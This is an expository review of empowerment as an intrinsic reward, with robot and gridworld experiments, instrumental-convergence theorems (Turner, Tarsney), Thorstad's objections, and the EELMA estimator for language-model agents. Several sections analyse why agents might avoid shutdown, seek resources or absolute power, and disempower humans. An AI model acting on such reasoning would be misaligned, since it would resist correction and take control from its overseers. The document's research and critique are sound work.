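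The controller was trained entirely in simulation. It then ran on a real Unitree Go2 robot without further training and pushed a 5.5 kg box, including around a wall, while an external motion-capture system tracked the positions. Yuan and colleagues give no success rate for these trials, so they show that the controller can work on hardware but not how reliably. The bonus was used only during training, and on the real robot the controller was carrying out a task it had already learned. The trials therefore provide little evidence about what a physical robot would do if it maximized empowerment.

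In simulations without obstacles, a simple reward for staying near the box worked as well as the empowerment bonus. When walls blocked the way, that reward failed. The only other method with notable success there was a bonus for novel positions of the box, which did somewhat worse than the empowerment bonus. A bonus for novelty of any kind failed even without walls. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from directing the robot's exploration to the box, with a smaller gain from measuring control over it.

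The bonus also depended on a good model of how the box moves. Yuan and colleagues combined a simple geometric rule for pushing with a neural network that learned corrections to it. With either the rule or a learned model alone, the robot failed at the tasks with walls.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues found mixed results for a similar bonus in gridworlds, where they could run more controlled comparisons. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, rewarded an agent when knowing its action improved a prediction of what it would see next. They compared this with a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar observations and with no bonus, in ten training runs each. The table gives the average number of time steps before the agent succeeded in eight episodes in a row, with runs that never got there counted as 10 million:

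| Task | No bonus | Empowerment bonus | Curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms to a goal | 6.7 million | 0.67 million | 0.33 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 2.7 million | 1.2 million |
| Fetch a key and reach a ball | 0.25 million | 0.21 million | 0.28 million |

The empowerment bonus helped a lot in the first task, though curiosity was faster still. It brought no significant improvement in the second. It was the best of the three in the last task, but its lead over no bonus was small and barely statistically significant.

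### Evolving a sensor

People chose the sensors in all these experiments, and the choice often determined what the agent did. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues also tried fixing the agent's available actions and using empowerment to select its sensor.

The agent moves as it did on the open grid, but it no longer senses its exact position. A source at the center of the grid emits a signal that weakens with distance. The agent's sensor has up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent, within a 21-by-21-cell square, and its reading is which detector picks up the strongest signal. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, which corresponds to log₂ 41 = 5.36 bits, but 20 possible readings can carry at most log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. The agent therefore can't distinguish all the cells, and the sensor's layout determines which ones it can.

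An evolutionary algorithm added and removed detectors at random and kept the five best layouts in each generation. A layout's score was the agent's four-step empowerment minus 0.001 bits for each detector. Klyubin and colleagues ran the algorithm at least ten times for each starting distance from 0 to 20 cells, with 1,000 generations per run.

Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters of detectors, which registered the agent's rough position relative to the source. From 12 cells on, they were thin arcs centered approximately on the source, which registered only its direction. Arcs had already appeared at shorter distances but scored lower there, so the best design switched abruptly from clusters to arcs once arcs scored higher. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. The exact distance of the switch probably depends on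 the size of the square. Detectors can be at most ten cells to either side of the agent, so from farther away, fewer of the agent's possible moves bring the source within their range.

When Klyubin and colleagues fixed the sensor and evolved the set of possible moves instead, many different designs were about equally good. They suggest that an agent can make up for differences between sets of moves by choosing its actions freely, but cannot choose what its sensors pick up. The experiment left out the energy use and mechanical limits of real muscles and motors, which they expect would narrow the range of good designs.

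## When gathering information raises empowerment

A better sensor raises an agent's empowerment by letting it distinguish more of the results of its actions. Knowing more about the current situation can raise it too, because the agent can then tell which action leads to which result. But learning raises empowerment only if it gives the agent control over something it couldn't control before. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment wasn't designed to favor exploration.

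### A door with four possible codes

Suppose a door opens to one of four equally likely codes. The agent has to enter one code, and its sensor registers only whether the door opens. If the agent doesn't know the code, each of its four actions opens the door with probability 1/4. Because all four actions have the same distribution over results, the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. If it knows the code, it can choose whether the door opens by entering the right code or a wrong one, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

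A note that rules out two of the four codes gives the agent partial control of the door. Each remaining code opens it with probability 1/2, and the ruled-out codes never do. This is the same channel as in the earlier example with "left" and "right", so its capacity is 0.322 bits. The first bit of information about the code therefore adds 0.322 bits of empowerment, and the second adds 0.678.

The value of knowing the code also depends on how many codes the agent can try. The table assumes that the agent may also leave the door alone, and that the door stays open once it has opened:

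| Tries allowed | Empowerment without the code | Empowerment with the code | Gain from knowing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 bits | 1 bit | 0.86 bits |
| 2 | 0.32 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 bits |
| 3 | 0.56 bits | 1 bit | 0.44 bits |
| 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With four tries, the agent can always open the door by entering every possible code. Reading the code would still give it 2 bits of information, but would not raise its empowerment.

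### Empowerment given a context

A context is information about the current situation that the actions under evaluation can't affect, such as the door's code. Klyubin and colleagues define contextual empowerment as the average capacity over the possible contexts, weighted by how often each occurs:

E(C) = Σ p(c) max I(A; S | C = c), with a separate maximum over p(a) for each context c

In the door example, empowerment is 1 bit in each of the four contexts, so contextual empowerment is 1 bit. Context-free empowerment is calculated from a single channel table averaged over all the contexts, and is 0.

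Conditioning on a context never lowers empowerment. To see why, suppose the agent chooses its actions in the same way in every context. The context C then carries no information about the action A by itself, so

I(A; S | C) = I(A; S, C) ≥ I(A; S)

The inequality holds because the result and the context together can't reveal less about the action than the result alone. For example, if the agent enters all four codes equally often, someone who sees only the door learns nothing about which code it entered, while someone who also knows the right code learns 0.811 bits on average. The agent can raise this to 1 bit by choosing its actions to suit each context, in this case by entering the right code half the time.

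The guarantee applies only to the average, because an agent can also learn that it has less control than it thought. Suppose a lever opens a gate only if someone has connected it, which happens half the time. An agent that doesn't know whether the lever is connected has 0.322 bits of empowerment. If the agent checks, it will have 1 bit if the lever is connected and 0 if it isn't, so its average empowerment rises to 0.5 bits.

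Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the smallest one that gives as much empowerment as knowing the full state. For the door, this context includes the code but not the color of the paint.

### Objective and subjective empowerment

Objective empowerment uses the true state of the world as its context, while subjective empowerment uses only what the agent knows, which is at most the full history of its actions and sensor readings. Klyubin and colleagues point out that the agent could in principle calculate the subjective value itself. If its sensor shows the full state, the two values are the same.

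The door gives the agent 1 bit of objective empowerment from the start, because one of the codes opens it whether or not the agent knows which. Subjective empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit when the agent reads the code, so only an agent that maximizes subjective empowerment has a reason to read it. If reading the code means walking away from the door, maximizing objective empowerment may even favor staying put. Most of the gridworld agents in the earlier experiments knew their exact state, so their behavior provides little evidence about information seeking.

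Wilson and colleagues define subjective empowerment using the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, which can be false. If the agent believes it has the right code for a door that someone has welded shut, its subjective empowerment is 1 bit and its objective empowerment is 0. Learning that the door is welded shut lowers the subjective value to 0. The rule that knowledge never lowers empowerment on average therefore holds only if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

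Both versions can also overstate an agent's control. If the door works but the agent is certain of the wrong code, both values are 1 bit, yet the door stays shut when the agent tries to open it. Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure "true empowerment", what an agent can actually do, but they have no operational definition of it.

In the T-shaped maze, an agent with accurate beliefs has 1 bit of empowerment before it sees the clue. After it sees the clue, its three actions lead to three different observations, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The clue provides 1 bit of information but adds only 0.585 bits of empowerment. A calculation based on the true position of the cheese would give 1.585 bits from the start.

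Wilson and colleagues propose the general hypothesis that exploratory actions lead to states of higher empowerment. The maze is one well-chosen case that supports it, but the door with four tries is a counterexample.

### Judging information before reading it

To seek information, the agent must use its own beliefs and also judge the benefit of reading the code before it knows what the code is. It can do this by calculating its empowerment after each of the four possible readings, which is 1 bit every time, and taking the average. If it instead averages its predictions before calculating empowerment, every code again has a 1/4 chance of opening the door, so the result is 0 and the agent has no reason to read the code.

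*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula that scores a plan by how much empowerment the agent will have afterwards, based on its current beliefs and planned actions. The formula averages the predictions over whatever the agent might observe on the way before it calculates empowerment, so an agent that followed it would gain nothing from reading the code.

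The same problem arises if reading the note and entering the code both fall within the horizon. An open-loop plan such as "read the note, then enter code 3" still has only a 1/4 chance of opening the door. The closed-loop plan "read the note, then enter the code written on it" always works.

However, a closed-loop agent with a two-step horizon already has 1 bit of empowerment before it reads the note, because it could read the note and then use the code. It may therefore stay near the note without ever reading it, like the Sokoban player that stood beside the box without pushing it. Reading the note raises its empowerment only if that leaves time for something else, such as walking through the door.

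### A robot that builds its own context

An agent's full history is its most informative context, but the number of possible histories soon becomes too large to handle. Klyubin and colleagues proposed compressing the history with a small "context automaton", a machine with a few internal states whose next state depends on its current state, the agent's action and the sensor reading. A search program looks for the automaton whose state, used as the context, gives the agent the most empowerment.

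Researchers tested this on an AIBO, a Sony robot dog, which lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random position every two seconds. A noisy infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. During the 1,000 head movements, they repeatedly put a book in front of the robot for 100 movements and then took it away. The book changed how the sensor readings depended on the head's position, but nobody told the robot whether the book was there.

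Klyubin and colleagues sorted the head positions and sensor readings into 2 to 15 bins each, which gave 196 combinations of bin counts. For each combination, an evolutionary algorithm searched for the best two-state automaton. An automaton scored lower if its state was correlated with the robot's next action, since a context must be independent of the action.

Depending on the bins, empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits without any context, from 0.61 to 2.15 bits when the calculation included whether the book was there, and from 0.56 to 2.15 bits with the evolved automata. Where knowing about the book made a significant difference, the search usually found an automaton that achieved nearly the same gain. Klyubin and colleagues report that the automaton's state matched the presence of the book well.

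That match is better evidence than the gain in bits, because dividing the data between two contexts leaves fewer trials in each, which inflates estimated empowerment. If actions have no effect, and actions and readings are each sorted into 15 bins, dividing 1,000 trials between two meaningless contexts produces a false gain of about 0.14 bits, according to the approximate formula for this case.

The study shows that maximizing empowerment can pick out a relevant feature of the surroundings without a label. It doesn't show a robot seeking information, because the AIBO moved its head at random and the search used the recorded data. The researchers also made the task easy by changing only one thing, which had two states, as did the automaton. They note that a book would not be a relevant context if the robot couldn't perceive it or if it didn't change the influence of the robot's actions.

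### How other intrinsic rewards differ

Researchers have proposed several other rewards that need no external goal. Information gain rewards observations that teach the agent about the world, and prediction error rewards observations that the agent failed to predict. The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied paths through actions and states. Its reward is a sum, with adjustable weights, of the entropy of the agent's choice of action and the entropy of the next state given that action (Kiefer, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*). Empowerment instead subtracts the entropy of the next state given the action.

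Three files show where these rewards disagree. Each displays one of four equally likely symbols:

- A page of random text shows a new symbol every time the agent opens it.
- A log file always shows the same symbol, which has no use.
- A password file always shows the same symbol, which is the code for the door.

The agent knows how each file works but not which symbols it will see. It gets one try at the door, can't decline to enter a code, and measures empowerment over the door alone. The table gives the reward in bits for the first and second reading of each file. Prediction error is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to the symbol, and the last column shows only the occupancy principle's reward for unpredictable states, with a weight of 1:

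| File | Increase in subjective empowerment | Information gain | Prediction error | Entropy of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 |
| Log file | 0, then 0 | 2, then 0 | 2, then 0 | 2, then 0 |
| Password file | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 | 2, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

An agent driven by prediction error can keep opening the random page forever. Belikov compares this to an empowerment maximizer staying with a toy. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* explains that some forms of curiosity avoid the noise by rewarding only novelty the agent can learn to predict. Information gain also gives no reward for the random page, but it rewards the useless log file as much as the password. Of the four rewards, only empowerment singles out the password.

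This difference matters for claims that empowerment is closely related to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents seek both preferred observations and information. Kiefer points out that without preferences, the theory's objective reduces to information gain about hidden states. He connects this to empowerment by treating the hidden states as ones the agent can control. The agent can't control the symbol in the log file, so reading it yields information gain but doesn't raise empowerment.

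The prediction that an empowerment maximizer will ignore the log file also depends on the sensor. Suppose the sensor registers the symbol on the screen, and the agent can open either of two log files. Before the agent reads them, each file is equally likely to show either symbol, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If it reads both and they differ, it can choose which symbol to display, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Reading useless files then raises its empowerment by giving it control over what it sees.

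Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared three of these approaches in their grid with two food sources, where the agent must visit a source to find out whether it is full. The occupancy agent traveled between the sources, although its reward included only the entropy of its actions. The active-inference agent, which preferred not to starve, usually settled near one source. At a setting where the two agents survived for about the same time, the occupancy agent switched sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps and the active-inference agent 3.8 times.

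The empowerment agent also stayed near one source and explored little. Its horizon was five steps and the sources were eight steps apart, so it couldn't take the other source into account. Its empowerment calculation also left out what it would observe on the way, so it couldn't account for a plan such as checking one source and leaving if it was empty. The experiment shows how this version of empowerment behaves with a short horizon, but it isn't a fair test of whether an empowerment maximizer would seek information it could use.

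## Why an agent with other goals might seek control

Developers normally train language-model agents to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, not to maximize empowerment. An agent could still act like an empowerment maximizer if a developer wrote empowerment into its training objective, if control helped it achieve its other goals, or if it imitated people, who tend to keep their options open.

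### An explicit objective

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to increase the user's empowerment rather than the model's own. They start from a common problem with coding assistants. The assistant suggests a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to fix where the assistant guessed wrong. A better assistant would write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

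Ellis and colleagues measure the programmer's control by a form of effective empowerment. It is the mutual information between the next token the programmer writes (a word or part of a word) and the text that comes later, given the text so far. This can't exceed the entropy of the next token. A programmer who types something easy to guess therefore exercises little control, and the assistant may as well type it. The method needs only finished programs, with no feedback from users:

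1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token after the cut, given everything before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities one by one, and stop before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest the tokens up to that point and no more.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. The assistant learns to suggest three tokens, because the fourth would lower the product from 0.92 to 0.46.

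The entropy is only an upper bound, so an unpredictable token doesn't necessarily give the programmer much control. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. The assistant takes over typing that involves little control, but the method doesn't check that it stops at important decisions.

In simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. In each round, it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the share of problems solved with an assistant trained by this method, using a threshold of about 0.8. The last column gives the best result among the alternatives, which included untrained assistants and assistants trained to suggest a fixed number of tokens:

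| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained to empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The gain is large in five of the six comparisons. In the other, Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer, it is within the margin of error.

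Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to solve a Python problem with two assistants. The participants did not know which assistant was which, and fourteen preferred the one trained to empower them. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. The other assistant was a model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. It made about 60% more suggestions, and they were nearly twice as long, so people may have preferred the first assistant simply because it interrupted them less.

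Users' preference for an assistant is also weak evidence that it empowers anyone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, looking for signs that it might disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment.

Ellis and colleagues train an assistant that hands control back to the user at decision points. They warn that someone could instead train an assistant to empower itself, which would create "a general power-seeking agent". The behavior of empowerment maximizers in gridworlds and simulations would be a direct guide to what such an agent might do. To argue that an agent without this objective would seek control, one has to show that control is useful for its goals or that it imitates others who seek control.

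### Usefulness for other goals

An agent sent to fetch coffee can't do it if someone switches it off first, and the same is true of almost any other errand. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made the best-known early arguments for it.

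Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, each of which has a reward. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its value, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total the agent can expect from state s onward.

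Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging the optimal value over a distribution of reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Each reward function represents a different goal, and E is the average over them. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

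### An example with two doors

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors, which lock behind it. Door A leads to four outcomes and door B to two others. The agent can choose any outcome behind the door it took, and it then stays there. Only the outcomes carry rewards, and each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

The agent has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment behind door A and 1 bit behind door B. The chance that all four rewards behind A are below x is x⁴, so the best of them averages 4/5. The best of the two behind B averages 2/3. These averages are the agent's POWER behind each door.

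The best of all six outcomes is equally likely to be any of them, so it lies behind A with probability 4/6 = 2/3. An agent that knows its rewards and maximizes them will therefore choose A for two goals in three and B for the remaining one. The odds in favor of A are the ratio of the numbers of outcomes, so in this kind of example each extra bit of empowerment doubles them:

| Outcomes behind A and B | Empowerment | Average best reward | Goals that favor A |
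|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2 and 1 bits | 0.80 and 0.67 | 67% |
| 100 and 50 | 6.64 and 5.64 bits | 0.99 and 0.98 | 67% |
| 100 and 1 | 6.64 and 0 bits | 0.99 and 0.50 | 99% |

The last column doesn't measure how much reward an agent would give up to go through door A. With four outcomes behind A and two behind B, 67% of goals favor A, but that share falls to 52% if opening A reduces the reward by 0.1, and to 39% if it reduces the reward by 0.2. With 100 outcomes behind A and 50 behind B, a reduction of 0.1 lowers the share from 67% to less than 1%, because the best reward behind B is nearly always within 0.1 of the best reward behind A.

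The agent also gives up its options once it has used them, so its empowerment falls to 0 when it settles on its favorite outcome. An empowerment maximizer would always choose A and then have no reason to pick an outcome.

### What the theorem proves

The two-in-three figure doesn't depend on the rewards being uniformly distributed. For any six different rewards, the highest is behind A in two thirds of the possible ways to assign them to the six outcomes.

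Turner and colleagues generalize this argument. They describe each way of behaving by how often it takes the agent to each state. One action offers at least as many options as another if swapping the labels of some states turns the other action's descriptions into a subset of its own. In the example, the two outcomes behind B correspond to any two of those behind A. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach the states behind each action only by taking that action.

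Under these conditions, for any reward function and any discount rate, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favor the action with more options as favor the other one. The proof pairs each arrangement that makes the smaller region better with one that makes the larger region better, by swapping the labels.

A less demanding condition is enough if the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only where it can end up matters. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so if it has at least two other places to stay, most arrangements of rewards across states make avoiding shutdown optimal. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, who can reach thousands of final situations by staying alive and only one by dying immediately.

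Here, "most" means only "at least half." Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise this bound to at least three quarters for a small example in which the agent could stay in any of three places other than shutdown. They suggest that as few as one in a million reward functions may make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Seeking POWER can still be a mistake for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a case where one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second route is optimal for two goals in three. The first state gives access to three final outcomes, but the second route reaches two of them sooner.

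Options also have less value for an agent that doesn't know how to use them. Anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal. By this measure, an agent can have more power in a place with two outcomes it knows how to reach than in one with three outcomes, two of which it would probably never find.

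### POWER and channel capacity

POWER and empowerment both increase with the number of outcomes an agent can reliably choose among, but POWER is the average best reward and empowerment is a number of bits. As outcomes are added, POWER approaches its maximum while empowerment keeps growing. In the example, a state with no options has 0 bits of empowerment but a POWER of 1/2, because the agent still receives some reward there.

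Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary horizon. Suppose an agent in a hall can enter either of two rooms and must return on the next step. Its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit at every odd horizon and 0 at every even one. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the agent's POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because it spends half its time in the better room and half in the hall.

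Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment, as usually defined, measures only the agent's influence over the final state. Two environments can offer the same number of final states at every horizon, even though only one lets the agent choose its intermediate state independently of its final state. POWER is higher in that environment, but empowerment is the same in both. They acknowledge that measuring the channel capacity over whole paths might solve this problem.

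The disadvantage of POWER is that someone has to choose the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution is for the agent to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Empowerment doesn't depend on goals, so it needs no such choice, but it also can't predict which action an agent with a particular goal will take.

### When the prediction is informative

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far the prediction holds when almost nothing is known about an agent's goals. His agents maximize expected utility in decision trees that end in one of several outcomes. He assumes that a goal stays equally likely when its utilities are rearranged among the outcomes, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions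 over outcomes.

If one situation offers every distribution over outcomes that another does and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. If the additional distributions extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival fits this pattern because a living agent can do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead. Free information also fits because the agent can ignore it.

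Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict the more likely choice for every distribution of goals that meets his assumptions. In his proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of influence. With ten outcomes, they work like this:

- It can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely.
- It can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/4.

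An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers to rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise its probability to 1/4, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/9. Channel capacity is 0.152 bits for ruling out an outcome and 0.133 bits for favoring one, so ranking the options by capacity wrongly predicts that every agent of the second type will choose to rule one out.

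Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility would rank any situation above absolute power. Instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do in a world with many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

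People usually know more about an agent's goals than Tarsney assumes, and this knowledge can strengthen or weaken the prediction. It can fill the gaps in his ranking, as the assumption of independent rewards does for the two doors. But it can also show that an agent has much less reason to seek absolute power. Suppose an agent only wants to fix a bug and has a 99% chance of succeeding with the access it has. Absolute power could add at most one percentage point. If a failed attempt to get that power would leave the bug unfixed, the attempt is worthwhile only if its risk of failure is below 1%. Tarsney allows for this case by making an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good.

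An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. If everyone in a group would accept any pizza toppings that anyone suggests, each member has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Why the theorems don't predict a takeover

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to theorems of this kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the still stronger claim that many agents will pursue power so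 far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that an agent would disempower people. An agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone, and it could seek POWER in order to save whales. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires have some biases, for example toward leaving less to chance. But Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

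In the next objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all its states as much the same. If the agent does treat them that way, counting the states each choice leads to is little help in predicting what it will do.

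His last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't describe how its goals came about. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favor one of those crimes, but that doesn't mean the person is helpful by chance. Training doesn't choose an AI system's goals at random either.

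Turner and Tadepalli give the best reply to this last objection by showing that the tendency doesn't require perfectly optimal agents. It is enough that a decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning that changing a parameter such as its reward function can redirect it toward other outcomes. Many procedures are, including some that learn. The rearrangements then describe the different agents that the same training process could produce, and more of the possible targets require keeping options open. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be reason enough to worry.

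The strength of this reply depends on how training goes wrong. If training misses the intended goal in an arbitrary direction, counting the possible goals is informative. If it produces something close to the intended goal, such as a slightly excessive fondness for green tea (Thorstad's example), the count is much less informative. The theorems don't establish which case is more realistic, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. Turner and colleagues also write that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. So Thorstad is right that the strong claim needs more evidence.

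A more modest argument avoids the Dreamland problem because it doesn't depend on counting states. An agent with an unfinished task can't finish it in Dreamland or after shutdown, so it has a reason to avoid both. This predicts that a language-model agent will want access, time or resources when its task needs them, and will stop wanting them when the task ends. Its designers can also make it averse to taking more than it needs, or give it the goal of stopping when someone tells it to.

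### Imitation of human behavior

A language model trained on human writing could learn to keep its options open by imitating people, without working out that options are useful. People save money, make backup copies and hold on to keys they may never need again. Ellis and colleagues note that psychologists use empowerment to explain some aspects of how people learn. If people behave partly like empowerment maximizers, a model that imitates them should too.

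A model can also learn from what people write about asking permission and respecting other people's property. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would consider infecting all living humans with tumors to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model recognized the relevant norms in a conversation, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task if a norm conflicted with its goal.

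An agent that learns by imitation should act like the people or characters whose situations most resemble its own. It might make a backup as a careful system administrator would, or resist shutdown as a fictional robot would. Imitation therefore predicts control seeking in some situations, but not in general.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving an agent the chance to obtain an extra password. If the agent seeks control because it is useful, it should take the password more often when the task requires it and stop seeking it once the task is done. If the agent is imitating people, changing its role from administrator to temporary contractor should affect how often it takes the password, even if the password is equally useful in both roles. An agent trained to maximize its own empowerment should take the password whenever it opens up new possibilities, even if the agent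 has no task.

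## Measuring empowerment from language-model agents' transcripts

Testing whether a language-model agent behaves like an empowerment maximizer requires a way to measure its control. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner, ICML 2026) introduced the first empowerment estimator for agents that read and write text. The estimator, EELMA, uses transcripts of what an agent observed and did at each step to estimate its empowerment in bits.

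The work began in MATS, a training program for AI-safety researchers. MATS's project summary, *EELMA* (2025), cites concern about power-seeking and the lack of methods for measuring power in language-model agents as the motivation. The published study's main claim is instead that empowerment indicates how capable an agent is.

### One action and a random future state

EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent actually does. The name comes from Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, who trained assistants to increase another agent's control. Their definition, which Song and colleagues adapt, uses a single action a instead of a sequence, and a future state s* at a random distance instead of a fixed horizon. The state lies k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, it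 is nine steps ahead on average. In a given state s, the information is

I(a; s* | s) = E[log₂ (P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s))]

The numerator is the probability of the future state given the current state and the action, and the denominator is its probability given the current state alone. Effective empowerment is the average of this quantity over the states the agent visits.

An action can carry information about a future state without causing it, because the agent keeps acting in between. Suppose an agent has an errand in either the kitchen or the garage, with equal probability, and announces which before it leaves. The announcement doesn't affect where the agent goes, but it shares 1 bit of information with the agent's later location. The original definition of empowerment rules this out by using an independent source of randomness to choose the actions. This isn't possible with transcripts,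 and Song and colleagues' agents pursued varied goals that were not included in the estimator's inputs. Their measure therefore combines what an action changes with what it reveals about the agent's plans.

### From text to bits

Counting results, as is done in small gridworlds, fails on ordinary text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that compares strings counts them as two. If every description of the current state is unique, each is paired with only one action, so the estimate is 0 bits. If only the wording of the replies varies, the estimate is too high, as with the 100 useless commands.

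EELMA compares meanings instead of strings:

1. A pretrained language model converts each observation and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small network compresses the list to 32 numbers.
2. Further networks score how well a future observation fits the present. One score uses the current observation and the action, and the other uses only the observation.
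3. Training presents 256 moments at a time. For each moment, both scores should be highest for the future that really followed and lower for futures from other transcripts.
4. The program subtracts the second score from the first and averages the differences.

Suppose a web page has two links, an agent follows each half the time, and each leads to a page that makes up 1% of all future observations. If the program looks one step ahead, knowing the chosen link raises the next page's probability from 1% to 100%, so the first score should be log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Without knowing the link, the probability is 50%, so the second score should be log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. The difference is 1 bit, the information in the choice of link. Subtracting the second score removes the 5.64 bits that come from knowing where the agent was. Those bits would be included in a single contrastive score as if they were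 control.

Each learned score also contains an error that may not cancel. Myers and colleagues used the same subtraction as a reward for their assistant, where a constant error is harmless because it adds the same amount to every option. Song and colleagues compare different agents, so an error that is larger for one agent than another can change the agents' ranking.

These errors also explain why some estimates are negative, although true mutual information never is. Each training objective gives a variational lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

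### Tests in two games

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of two games in which they could also estimate empowerment by counting outcomes in the exact game states. In a 5-by-5 gridworld, GPT-4o-mini had to reach a random cell. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to rearrange four disks on three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the values from counting.

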